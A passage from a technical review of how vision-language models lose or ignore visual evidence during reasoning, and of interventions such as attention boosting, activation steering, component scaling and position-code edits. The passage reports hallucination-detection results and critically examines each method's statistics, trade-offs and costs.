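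Low attention might still matter when the model is confident. On MMMU-Pro, confident answers with little attention on the image were unusually likely to be wrong in two of the three models, but MathVista showed no such pattern. Raghu and Pandev suggest that a model can stop attending to a diagram once it has extracted the quantities and only algebra remains. They tried rejecting the 5% of otherwise accepted answers with the least image attention during reasoning. This lowered the error rate by up to 1.9 percentage points in six tests and raised it in the other 12, so the rule is useful only when the type of question is known in advance.

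The results also leave out responses that reached the 8,192-token limit. For Qwen3-VL-2B on MMMU-Pro, these were 42% of the total. The results therefore miss many of the longest chains of reasoning, where we would expect the loss to be greatest.

### Reliance on the words already written

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measured the opposite quantity, which is how much attention goes to the model's own earlier words. Their Prelim Attention Score, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, is

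score(k) = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

for an object word at position k, where j runs over the words the model has already written and Aₕ is the attention weight in head h of the H heads in a layer. By default the score uses only the first layer. Suppose a model has written "a plate, a knife and a" and continues with "fork". A high score means that much of the attention for "fork" went to the earlier words, which the team takes as a warning that the fork may not exist.

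The team tested the score on photographs from two collections, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. The score separated hallucinated objects from real ones with an average AUC of 0.85. In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) describes it as a tool that can run alongside a model and might eventually support reliability checks in areas such as medical imaging. However, the three models date from 2023, and the photographs show everyday scenes.

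The score is weaker evidence about why models hallucinate. In the first layer, a word's query comes only from its own embedding, so the attention weights can't reflect anything later layers compute about the scene. The score also tends to rise through a description because later words have more text to attend to. If hallucinations are more common near the end, some of the score's success may come from word position. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would test this.

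Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They kept the text that the model had written so far, replaced the photograph with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. The replacements included at least one photograph of each object category. If "fork" is about as likely with the other photographs as with the right one, the image contributed little to it. In terms of entropy,

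dependence on the image = H(next word | text so far) − H(next word | text so far, image)

Low dependence on the image identified hallucinations with an average AUC of 0.75. Comparing the object word's logit under the correct image with its logits under the replacement images raised the average to 0.82, and on MiniGPT-4 this comparison did slightly better than the attention score. These results support the claim that many hallucinated objects depend little on the image, and they do not rely on the assumption that attention measures influence. The method is slow because each replacement image requires another run of the model.

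### Visual and textual focus across layers

The image's influence can also change from layer to layer while the model computes a single word. Ye, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ebb and Flow of Multimodal Focus*, compared two kinds of attention in each layer of ten models from the Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA families. They rescaled each kind to run from 0 to 1 across the layers and calculated

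R(l) = attention among image tokens − attention from answer tokens to the question

On average over 2,000 questions, attention to the question dominated in early layers, attention among image tokens dominated in middle layers, and attention to the question dominated again in late layers. The team calls the middle stretch the visual relay window. It was longer and ended later for questions about details than for questions requiring high-level reasoning. When the team sampled five answers to each of 200 questions, unsupported answers tended to have shorter windows and less attention to the image afterwards.

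Ye and colleagues interpret the window as the stage where the model assembles the evidence for its answer. The causal mask complicates this reading because image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them. A rise in attention among those image tokens therefore only means that they attend less to the few tokens before the image. Any differences between kinds of question must come from the images or from the attention of the answer tokens.

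The team used activation patching to test whether the window affects the answer. They paired a supported and an unsupported answer to the same question, then, starting where the answers diverged, copied the image tokens' vectors from the supported run into the unsupported one. Copying them in the window's layers made 41.4% of the unsupported answers supported, compared with 8.7% for all the layers before the window and 11.2% for all the layers after it. Windows of the same width, shifted by one or two layers, averaged 27.6%.

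These figures would be strong evidence for the window, but it is unclear how the patch could have had any effect. Both runs have the same image and question, and the image tokens come before the answer. The causal mask should therefore make the image tokens' vectors identical, so copying them should change nothing. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't yet establish that the window matters.

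#### Changing the window

Ye and colleagues also built an intervention called TRACE, which adds small trained modules to a frozen VLM. It works in three steps:

1. A predictor estimates which layers belong to the window.
2. In those layers, a scheduler strengthens or weakens attention among the image tokens that the question attends to most.
3. In the layers after the window, the answer tokens get a small push towards the same image tokens.

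Across four models and seven benchmarks, TRACE raised accuracy by an average of 2.98 percentage points. The gain was largest (4.33 points) on the three benchmarks that test hallucination, simple visual judgements and counting. On four benchmarks, the unmodified Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with a controller of almost the same size but no information about the window, and 78.2% with TRACE. The window therefore seems to be a useful place to intervene, even if its role in a normal run is uncertain. Part of the gain may come from letting the question influence how the model processes the image tokens, which the causal mask normally prevents.

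More attention to the image did not always help. Removing the third step raised accuracy on MathVista from 76.8% to 77.6% but lowered it on the other three benchmarks. The MathVista result is consistent with Raghu and Pandev's suggestion that a model needs the image less for some mathematical questions once it has extracted the relevant quantities.

### Removing or replacing the image midway

A model that attends less to the image hasn't necessarily lost the visual evidence, because its text may already contain it. The words may state the evidence, as in "the banana is blue". The text tokens' internal vectors may also hold visual information that the words don't express, as the question's tokens did in the patching experiments. Removing the image partway through an answer tests whether the text is enough.

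*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) stopped a model midway through its reasoning, removed the image and had the model finish without it. Accuracy on a hard subset of MathVista fell by only about 2%. The paper interprets this small drop as visual forgetting, meaning that the model had stopped using the image. But the drop would also be small if the first half of the reasoning already contained everything the model needed from the image.

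*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) deleted the image tokens at different points in the response. Deleting them early lowered accuracy, and the later they were deleted, the smaller the drop. *Reasoning with Fewer Eyes* uses this to save memory and computation by deleting all the image tokens once the model has written a small number of words.

Early deletion did more harm on WeMath and LogicVista, which test mathematical and logical reasoning, than on HallusionBench. Yet HallusionBench showed the strongest link between low image attention and errors in Raghu and Pandev's data. Both results could hold if the important difference arises early. In Raghu and Pandev's data, wrong answers on HallusionBench already had less attention on the image than correct ones at the first reasoning token. A model that misreads an altered map at the start might gain little from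 seeing it for longer. The deletion results also suggest that not all mathematical questions stop needing the image early.

#### Swapping one image for another

Replacing the image is more informative than removing it, because the new image and the old text then support different answers. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. They had a model reason about the first image, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning and swapped in the second image. If the model actually checks the image as it continues, it should give the second image's answer.

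All 15 models were less accurate than when they answered about the second image from scratch. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1% for the largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking. Models trained for long reasoning lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 percentage points, while the version trained to follow instructions lost 17.9. The second images were not much harder, since accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when the models saw them separately.

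The team then left the earlier reasoning in place but added a user message asking the model to check the image again. Accuracy for the largest model rose to 85.4%, almost as high as without the earlier reasoning. The user message also raised attention to the image much more than the model's own sentence did. The model could therefore still use the image despite the length of the text, but it had mostly continued from what it had already written.

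In the previous section's terms, the visual evidence is closer to being overridden than lost, though here the competing signal is the model's own text. The swap is artificial, since images don't normally change during an answer, and relying on accurate notes is not a mistake. But the experiment suggests that when the notes are wrong, the model will often fail to correct them, even after it writes that it is checking the image.

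### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects a model's use of images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately in four environments: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, making 12 from two cards, pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), and finding objects in a simulated home. Training raised the success rate in Sokoban, for example, from 13% to 80%.

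They also asked simple questions about single images, such as how many holes or boxes there were. Accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment did not improve accuracy. To find out what had changed, they trained small neural-network probes to predict the answers from the encoder's output and from two backbone layers, at 11 stages of the model's training.

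| Model and environment | Correct answers before training | Encoder probe, range during training | Layer 17 probe, before → highest reported | Layer 35 probe, before → highest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, frozen lake | 28.9% | 65.6–68.9% | 80.6% → 93.3% | 80.6% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Sokoban | 25.0% | 20.7–23.6% | 47.9% → 63.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, frozen lake | 42.2% | 70.6–74.4% | 78.9% → 85.0% | 88.9% → 91.7% |

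Before training, the backbone probes were right far more often than the models, so the models left much of the available evidence unused. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because the probes had been trained on these exact questions and the models had not.

Probe accuracy rose at the backbone layers during training but stayed roughly flat at the encoder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved how the model uses visual information, not how it extracts it. But the encoder probe is a poor test of extraction. In Sokoban, even before training, it was right less than half as often as the layer 17 probe. This backbone gets the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have held information that the probe missed. The team also cautions that training may have changed the encoder's vectors without affecting the probe's accuracy.

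Relative attention to image tokens rose only from 0.340 to 0.358 during training. To test whether such a shift could improve the answers, the team added a constant λ to the attention scores of all image tokens in the second half of the untrained model's layers:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + λM)

M is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. Favouring image tokens raised accuracy by between 1.1 points with the cards (two more correct answers out of 180) and 5.0 points on the frozen lake (nine more out of 180). Favouring text tokens instead lowered accuracy on the frozen lake from 28.9% to 23.3%.

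The experiment shows that too little attention to the image can limit accuracy, but it doesn't show that the small shift in attention during training caused most of the improvement. In another version, the team trained the size of the push, and relative attention in Sokoban rose from 0.411 to 0.632, about 12 times the increase they report for reinforcement learning.

These questions also have one-word answers, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning slows or speeds up the loss of visual evidence in long responses. The thinking models show larger drops than their counterparts after an image swap, which suggests that training for long reasoning may make a model rely more on its own text. However, the two groups differ in more than reinforcement learning. Repeating the image swap at several points during one model's training would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from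 the other differences.

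## Choosing and testing an intervention that restores visual evidence

A repair can help only if it matches the fault. The table lists four faults, with the blue banana as the example of a colour error.

| Fault | Typical sign | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens don't read the evidence | A probe finds the colour in the image tokens but not at the text positions | Raise attention from the tokens that should read it |
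| The prior outweighs the evidence | The blue image raises the logit of "blue", but "yellow" stays ahead | Steer, or weaken the components that favour the prior |
| The model misplaces objects | Position codes are weak or in the wrong order | Strengthen the position codes |
| The encoder never recorded the evidence | Probes fail on the encoder's output | Enlarge the relevant area or retrain |

Most of these repairs edit internal vectors during a run and leave the model's weights alone. They can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. If a model's accuracy is a, and the repair corrects a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones, the new accuracy is

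a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

If a model is right 90% of the time and an intervention makes 5% of its right answers wrong, accuracy falls by 4.5 percentage points. To keep accuracy at 90%, the intervention also has to correct 45% of the answers that were originally wrong.

### Making attention read more from the image

As in the reinforcement learning study, an experimenter can add a constant λ to the attention scores s, but only where chosen tokens read from chosen image tokens:

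s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + λ if i is in R and j is in E, and sᵢⱼ otherwise

R contains the tokens that should read the evidence, and E the image tokens that hold it. If the tokens in E had a share q of a reader's attention, their new share is

q′ = q·e^λ / (q·e^λ + 1 − q)

With q = 5% and λ = 1, the share rises to 12.5%. The combined share of all other tokens, including the words of the question, falls from 95% to 87.5%.

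When E is the whole image, as it was in that study, the weights on the banana and on the wall grow by the same factor, so the boost can't correct a head that attends to the wall instead of the banana. Redirecting gaze heads to a region can correct this, but someone has to choose the region.

The choice of R also matters. Salazar and colleagues object to methods that raise only the last token's attention to the image, because these act only on the direct pathway. They discuss the method from *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which modifies this attention. Patching by Salazar and colleagues showed that answers about spatial relations depend on information gathered in the question's tokens. For such questions, they suggest changing how information passes from the image to the question's tokens, or from those tokens to the last token.

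Their knockout results also support the objection, because accuracy on relations fell much more when the question tokens were cut off from the image than when the last token was. The team also suggests that the direct pathway sometimes adds noise, and boosting the last token could increase that noise.

The objection doesn't rule out a benefit. The patching experiments used only pairs that the model answered correctly, but a repair has to work on those it gets wrong. If the question's tokens fail to collect a relation, the last token might still get it from the image tokens if its attention to them is boosted. Salazar and colleagues did not test a repair on either route. A direct test would use questions the model gets wrong and apply the same λ to the last token in one run and to the question's tokens in another. For relations, the question's tokens would need the boost in the early or middle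 layers, before the transfer is complete.

#### Moving information between layers

*Same Task, Different Circuits* proposes another way to help text tokens read the image, called back-patching. The experimenter runs the model once, then copies the image tokens' vectors from a later layer m into an earlier layer l and continues from there:

hₗ(k) ← hₘ(k) for every image position k, with m > l

The idea is that image tokens become similar to text only late in the network, after the text positions have already taken in much of their information from the image. If the banana's tokens are easiest to use at layer 20 but the question's tokens attend to them at layer 12, copying the layer 20 vectors back lets the question's tokens use the more developed version.

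Earlier results give two reasons for caution. Part of the apparent delay comes from the logit lens, and later vectors may have lost detail, as the image tokens' values did in LLaVA-OneVision.

Information can also move forwards. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* adds residual connections across layers for the last token. In its simplest form, such a connection is

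hₘ(last) ← hₘ(last) + β·hₗ(last), with l < m

where β sets its strength. This can help if the last token held the evidence at layer l and later layers weakened it. It can't help if the evidence never reached the last token. The paper finds the places for these connections by patching runs on corrupted images, and Salazar and colleagues warn that corruption may activate routes the model doesn't normally use.

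### Steering towards the visual answer

When the evidence reaches the output but loses to the prior, a repair can weaken the prior. An early method, visual contrastive decoding (Leng and colleagues, 2024), does this at the output without editing any internal vectors. The model processes the real image and a distorted copy, and the method combines the two sets of logits:

z′ = (1 + α)·z(real image) − α·z(distorted image)

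Suppose the real image gives "blue" a logit of 2 and "yellow" a logit of 3, and the distorted image gives them 0 and 4. With α = 1, "blue" gets 4 − 0 = 4 and "yellow" gets 6 − 4 = 2, so the answer changes to "blue". If the two images produce the same logits, z′ equals z. The method can therefore amplify evidence that already affects the logits, but it can't recover evidence lost before reaching them.

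Steering instead adds a chosen direction to the internal vectors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built one from 200 of their colour conflicts, such as the blue banana and its yellow original. At a chosen layer, they averaged each run's vectors over all token positions, then subtracted the average for the original images from the average for the altered ones:

d = mean(h altered) − mean(h original)

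In a new run, they added αd at every position and continued while the model wrote its answer. Adding it only at the last token had no effect.

They also tried a version based on a sparse autoencoder. They chose the 50 features most characteristic of altered images and the 50 most characteristic of originals, raised the first group by αᵥ and lowered the second by αₚ. They decoded the features before and after the change and added only the difference to the model's vectors. Replacing the vectors with the autoencoder's output had lowered accuracy by 2–5% in pilot tests, because the reconstruction loses information.

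The team tested both versions on the remaining 293 conflicts.

| Model | Accuracy before | Linear steering: layer, corrected / spoiled, gain | Autoencoder steering: layer, corrected / spoiled, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 12, 6 / 2, +1.4 | 4, 6 / 0, +2.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 3, 16 / 6, +3.4 | 3, 14 / 3, +3.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 6, 11 / 1, +3.4 | 3, 8 / 2, +2.0 |

For InternVL2, linear steering corrected 16 answers and spoiled six, so the net gain was

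(16 − 6) / 293 = 3.4%

The gains are small, and the reported layer is the best of five that the team tried for each model. The paper doesn't describe using a separate set of questions to choose it. The team also tried six non-zero strengths for linear steering and up to 24 combinations for the autoencoder. Even ignoring this search, the evidence for some gains is weak. If steering were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time.

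The effect of linear steering in InternVL2 depended heavily on the layer. Steering gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 (a single answer) at layer 26. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call layer 26 the crossover, where the visual answer overtakes the prior, although the average crossover in their own table is at about layer 21. Steering near either layer achieved almost nothing. They conclude that the crossover shows where a decision becomes visible but doesn't identify where to change it.

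#### What the steering direction contains

The 200 training pairs involve many objects and colours, so a direction averaged over all of them can't represent a specific colour such as blue. It may represent something like "this object has an unusual colour", or traces of the image editing. Either could make a model less likely to answer with the usual colour. The team did not report testing random directions of the same length, or testing the averaged direction on ordinary photographs, where the usual colour is the right answer.

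Nooralahzadeh and colleagues credit the autoencoder with more precise control, because it uses 50 separate visual features instead of one push. But the formula works out to nearly the same thing. If d_j is the decoder's direction for feature j and z_j is the feature's activation, the added vector is

δ = αᵥ Σ d_j (visual features) − Σ min(z_j, αₚ)·d_j (prior features)

Only the second sum depends on the image, because a feature's activation can't fall below zero. The features are also uncertain. The autoencoder has 16,384 features for vectors with 4,096 entries, and the team apparently trained it on only a few hundred averaged vectors.

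### Weakening components that favour a false "yes"

Liu and colleagues used scaling to test the components they had linked to object hallucination. They multiplied each component's output by a number s below 1:

h′ = s·h

The team used 100 questions from the adversarial part of POPE to choose s from four values, then reported results for another 400. Scaling reduced false "yes" answers about absent objects by 40–76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

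Accuracy hides most of the cost. If half the questions concern objects that are present, as in the 100 selection questions, the share of present objects that a model misses is

missed = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false "yes" rate

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Model | Components scaled, s | Accuracy | False "yes" | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12, 0.25 | 88.2% → 87.2% | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% |
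| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 10, 0.5 | 88.5% → 88.5% | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20, 0.5 | 84.8% → 84.6% | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6, 0.5 | 88.4% → 86.4% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 16, 0.5 | 88.0% → 87.8% | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.4% |

In Llama-3.2-Vision, false "yes" answers fell by 14.0 points while missed objects rose by 14.4. The scaling seems to have made the models say "no" more often, without making them better at telling present objects from absent ones. That may be useful where a false "yes" is the more dangerous error, but it doesn't restore visual evidence. A simple test would be to subtract a constant from the "yes" logit without scaling the components. If that reduced false "yes" answers and increased missed objects by the same amounts, the scaling would offer no extra benefit.

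The percentages for Qwen3-VL, Llama and InternVL3-8B also don't fit 400 questions. For example, 18.4% of 200 questions about absent objects would be 36.8 answers, whereas 18.4% of 250 is exactly 46. These figures may cover all 500 questions, including the ones the team used to choose s. The team chose s from only four values, so the overlap probably changed the results little.

In LLaVA, the hallucination components were spread so widely that scaling all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. Scaling only the strongest ten avoided that loss but gave just four fewer false "yes" answers out of 200. Scaling the strongest three or five raised the false "yes" rate to 6.5%.

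#### Comparing scaling with other edits

Scaling random components raised the false "yes" rate by 0.7 to 7.2 points in the three models tested this way, so the choice of components mattered. However, in InternVL3-14B, halving the outputs of the grounding components, which the models need to answer better than chance, also lowered the false "yes" rate on the 100 selection questions, from 20% to 8%, and raised accuracy from 87% to 89%. Mildly reducing the outputs of either group can therefore make a model say "yes" less often.

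The team also tested inference-time intervention, a steering method developed for text-only models. It trains a probe on each attention head to separate correct answers from hallucinations, then adds the probe's direction ŵ to the outputs o of the heads with the best probes:

o′ = o + ασŵ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the training outputs along ŵ. Steering reduced false "yes" answers by an average of 4.1 points across the five models, compared with 7.4 for scaling. InternVL3-8B was an exception, as steering reduced them by 11.0 points and scaling by 10.0.

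The effect depended on the sign of α. On the selection questions, a strongly positive α raised InternVL3-8B's false "yes" rate from 20% to 74%. A strongly negative α lowered it to 6%, but also reduced the share of present objects that the model found from 94% to 78%.

A third method removes a direction instead of adding one. If d̂ is the unit-length direction from correct answers to hallucinations, it computes

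h′ = h − α(h · d̂)d̂

This didn't reduce hallucinations in any of the three models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that no single direction describes the problem well, since the leading direction captured only 45–69% of the variation in each component's activity during hallucinations. That is plausible, but the direction with the most variation isn't necessarily the one that most influences the answer.

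*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) similarly subtracts a direction from the image tokens. This direction represents the object that the model wrongly mentions, such as a fork. Removing it should make the model less likely to mention a fork whether or not the picture contains one, so a fair test also needs photographs that do contain forks.

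### Strengthening position codes

Cui and colleagues tried to correct errors about where objects are. They had found that the vision encoder supplies most of the position information in several VLMs, so they edited the image tokens before these entered the backbone. They trained linear probes to read an object's side of the image, then used the probes' directions pᵢ:

eₜ ← eₜ + αpᵢ, for every image token t and every direction i

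The edit needs no information about which object the question concerns or where it is.

It is less obvious why this should strengthen a position code. Read literally, the formula adds the same vector to every image token, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. With a two-way probe, the learned parts of the "left" and "right" directions are also opposites, so adding both equally would mostly cancel them. The experiment may have combined the directions in a way the formula leaves out, or later layers may turn this shared shift into a stronger position signal.

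The team tested the edit on COCO-spatial, a set of questions about everyday photographs such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" The table gives strict accuracy on 440 items, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly with the two options in both orders. Guessing would score 25%.

| Condition | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 0.53 |
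| Random directions, best strength for each item | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Position directions, best strength for each item | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Position directions, one strength for all items | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Position directions, strength 6, every item tested again | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| No edit, prompt to reason step by step | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.82 is an upper bound, because the team tried many strengths on each wrong answer and counted the item as corrected if any of them worked. A user couldn't do this without knowing the right answer. Random directions tested the same way reached only 0.65, so the position directions have a specific effect beyond the benefit of trying many strengths.

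Using one strength for all items lowers Qwen's figure to 0.77, but the team chose this strength on the same wrong answers that it used to measure the effect. Both figures also assume that every answer that was right before the edit stayed right. When the team set the strength to 6 and tested all 440 items again, about 65 of Qwen's 176 wrong answers became right and 17 of its 264 right answers became wrong. The gain was therefore

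(65 − 17) / 440 = 10.9 percentage points

This is half the gain one would expect from the 0.82. For Gemma, the intervention corrected about 47 answers but made about 43 correct ones wrong, so there was almost no net gain.

The team also chose the intervention's strength on about 70% of Qwen's wrong answers and tested it on the rest. The intervention corrected ten of 31 left-right errors and eight of 21 above-below errors, or 35% overall, while random directions corrected 17%. For Gemma, it corrected nine of 41 left-right errors, only two more than random directions did.

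Asking Qwen to reason step by step gave an accuracy of 0.75, and the edit at strength 6 gave 0.71. The prompt corrected 65% of the wrong answers but made 18% of the right ones wrong, compared with 37% and 6% for the edit. The same prompt worsened the performance of Gemma, which often described the positions correctly and then gave the answer for the wrong object. The edit's effect is evidence that position codes contribute to these errors, even where a prompt works better in practice.

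#### The cost on other questions

Because the edit changes every image token, it can interfere with tasks unrelated to position. Cui and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from each of seven other benchmarks. At strength 6, Qwen's accuracy fell on all seven, including drops from 61.6% to 56.6% on GQA and from 89.0% to 85.6% on POPE. Gemma's accuracy fell five points on AI2D, which tests diagram understanding, but rose 1.6 points on GQA.

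Stronger edits did more damage. At strength 13, Qwen lost about 16 points on GQA. A strength of 3 kept every loss within two points and preserved about three quarters of the repair. A user could also apply the edit only to questions about position, if another program could reliably recognise those questions.

### Retraining when the evidence is missing

None of these edits can recover a detail that the encoder missed. If low resolution caused the miss, the simplest repair is to enlarge the relevant area. *Constructive Distortion* (Dalal, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) automates something similar. The model answers once, the method warps the image according to the answer tokens' attention, and the model answers again. Salazar and colleagues suggest that for text-mediated tasks, the question's tokens may be a better guide than the answer's.

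If enlarging the image doesn't help, developers can retrain part of the model, but they should first find which part fails. When the encoder already held the evidence, Fu and colleagues got the largest improvement from fine-tuning the language model. Retraining the encoder makes more sense when probes can't recover the evidence from its output.

Training on answers alone may not be enough, because it can reward a model that ignores the image. Developers can add a second loss that supervises the image tokens directly:

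L = L_answer + β·(1/n) Σ ‖g(hₗ(k)) − vₖ‖²

Here hₗ(k) is the vector of image token k at layer l, n is the number of image tokens, and g is a small trainable network. The target vₖ describes the same image patch as token k, and could come from a strong vision encoder or from labels for objects, colours or depth. The constant β sets the weight of this loss relative to the usual one. The added loss encourages the model to keep a colour in its image tokens even when the question doesn't require it.

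If the target for this loss comes from an encoder that also misses small cracks, training towards it won't teach the model to detect them. A lower loss shows only that the image tokens record more. The backbone could still answer "yellow", so developers need to check the answers with new counterfactual pairs.

### Checking for spoiled answers, lost detail and transfer

A test of a repair should include cases where the old answer was right. If a model calls blue bananas yellow, the test should also include ordinary yellow bananas, because a repair that merely suppresses "yellow" would pass on the blue bananas and fail on the yellow ones. Green bananas are also useful, because the repaired model should call them green and not just avoid "yellow". Researchers should choose the layer and strength on one set of images, then keep both unchanged and test every item in another set. For comparison,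 they should run the same search for the best setting on random directions or components, as Cui and colleagues did.

A repair can destroy visual details that short answers may not reveal. The researchers could ask the repaired model about other properties of the same image, such as the colour of the wall or the number of plates. They could also have it describe the whole scene, then count the correct details lost and the false ones added. These checks are especially important for back-patching and edits to every image token, because both alter evidence that the original question doesn't cover.

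Transfer tests need similar care. Intervening on the hallucination components that Liu and colleagues found with POPE also reduced some errors on AMBER, but the test used only questions whose correct answer was "no". Any change that makes a model answer "no" more often would raise accuracy on those questions, so the result doesn't establish that visual evidence had more influence.

The evidence of transfer is stronger for edits to position codes. Cui and colleagues trained a probe on staged photographs of object pairs, chose the edit's strength using some of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right errors on everyday photographs, and tested the edit on other such errors. It corrected 46.9% of the test errors, compared with 6.2% for edits in random directions. With probes trained on the relations themselves, the edit also corrected 13 of 20 held-out errors about "on" and "under" (random directions corrected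 3) and 14 of 20 about "in front" and "behind" (random directions corrected 6).

More surprisingly, applying the left-right probe to above-below errors corrected 33% of them, almost as many as a probe trained on vertical positions (35%), although the left-right probe could identify vertical positions only 60% of the time. The team thinks this suggests a shared code for "first" and "second". The edit might also help largely regardless of the particular direction used, which a test with reversed directions could check.

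Transfer to stronger models is harder to measure because they make fewer of these mistakes. Qwen2-VL-7B got only 11 of 279 COCO-spatial items wrong, and the edit corrected three. Qwen3-VL-8B got six of 440 wrong, and the edit corrected four. Random directions corrected none in either model. But with so few errors to correct, the edit would do more harm than good if it changed even a small share of right answers to wrong ones. If it did so at the 6.4% rate found in the 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B would make about 28 new mistakes in exchange for the four corrections.
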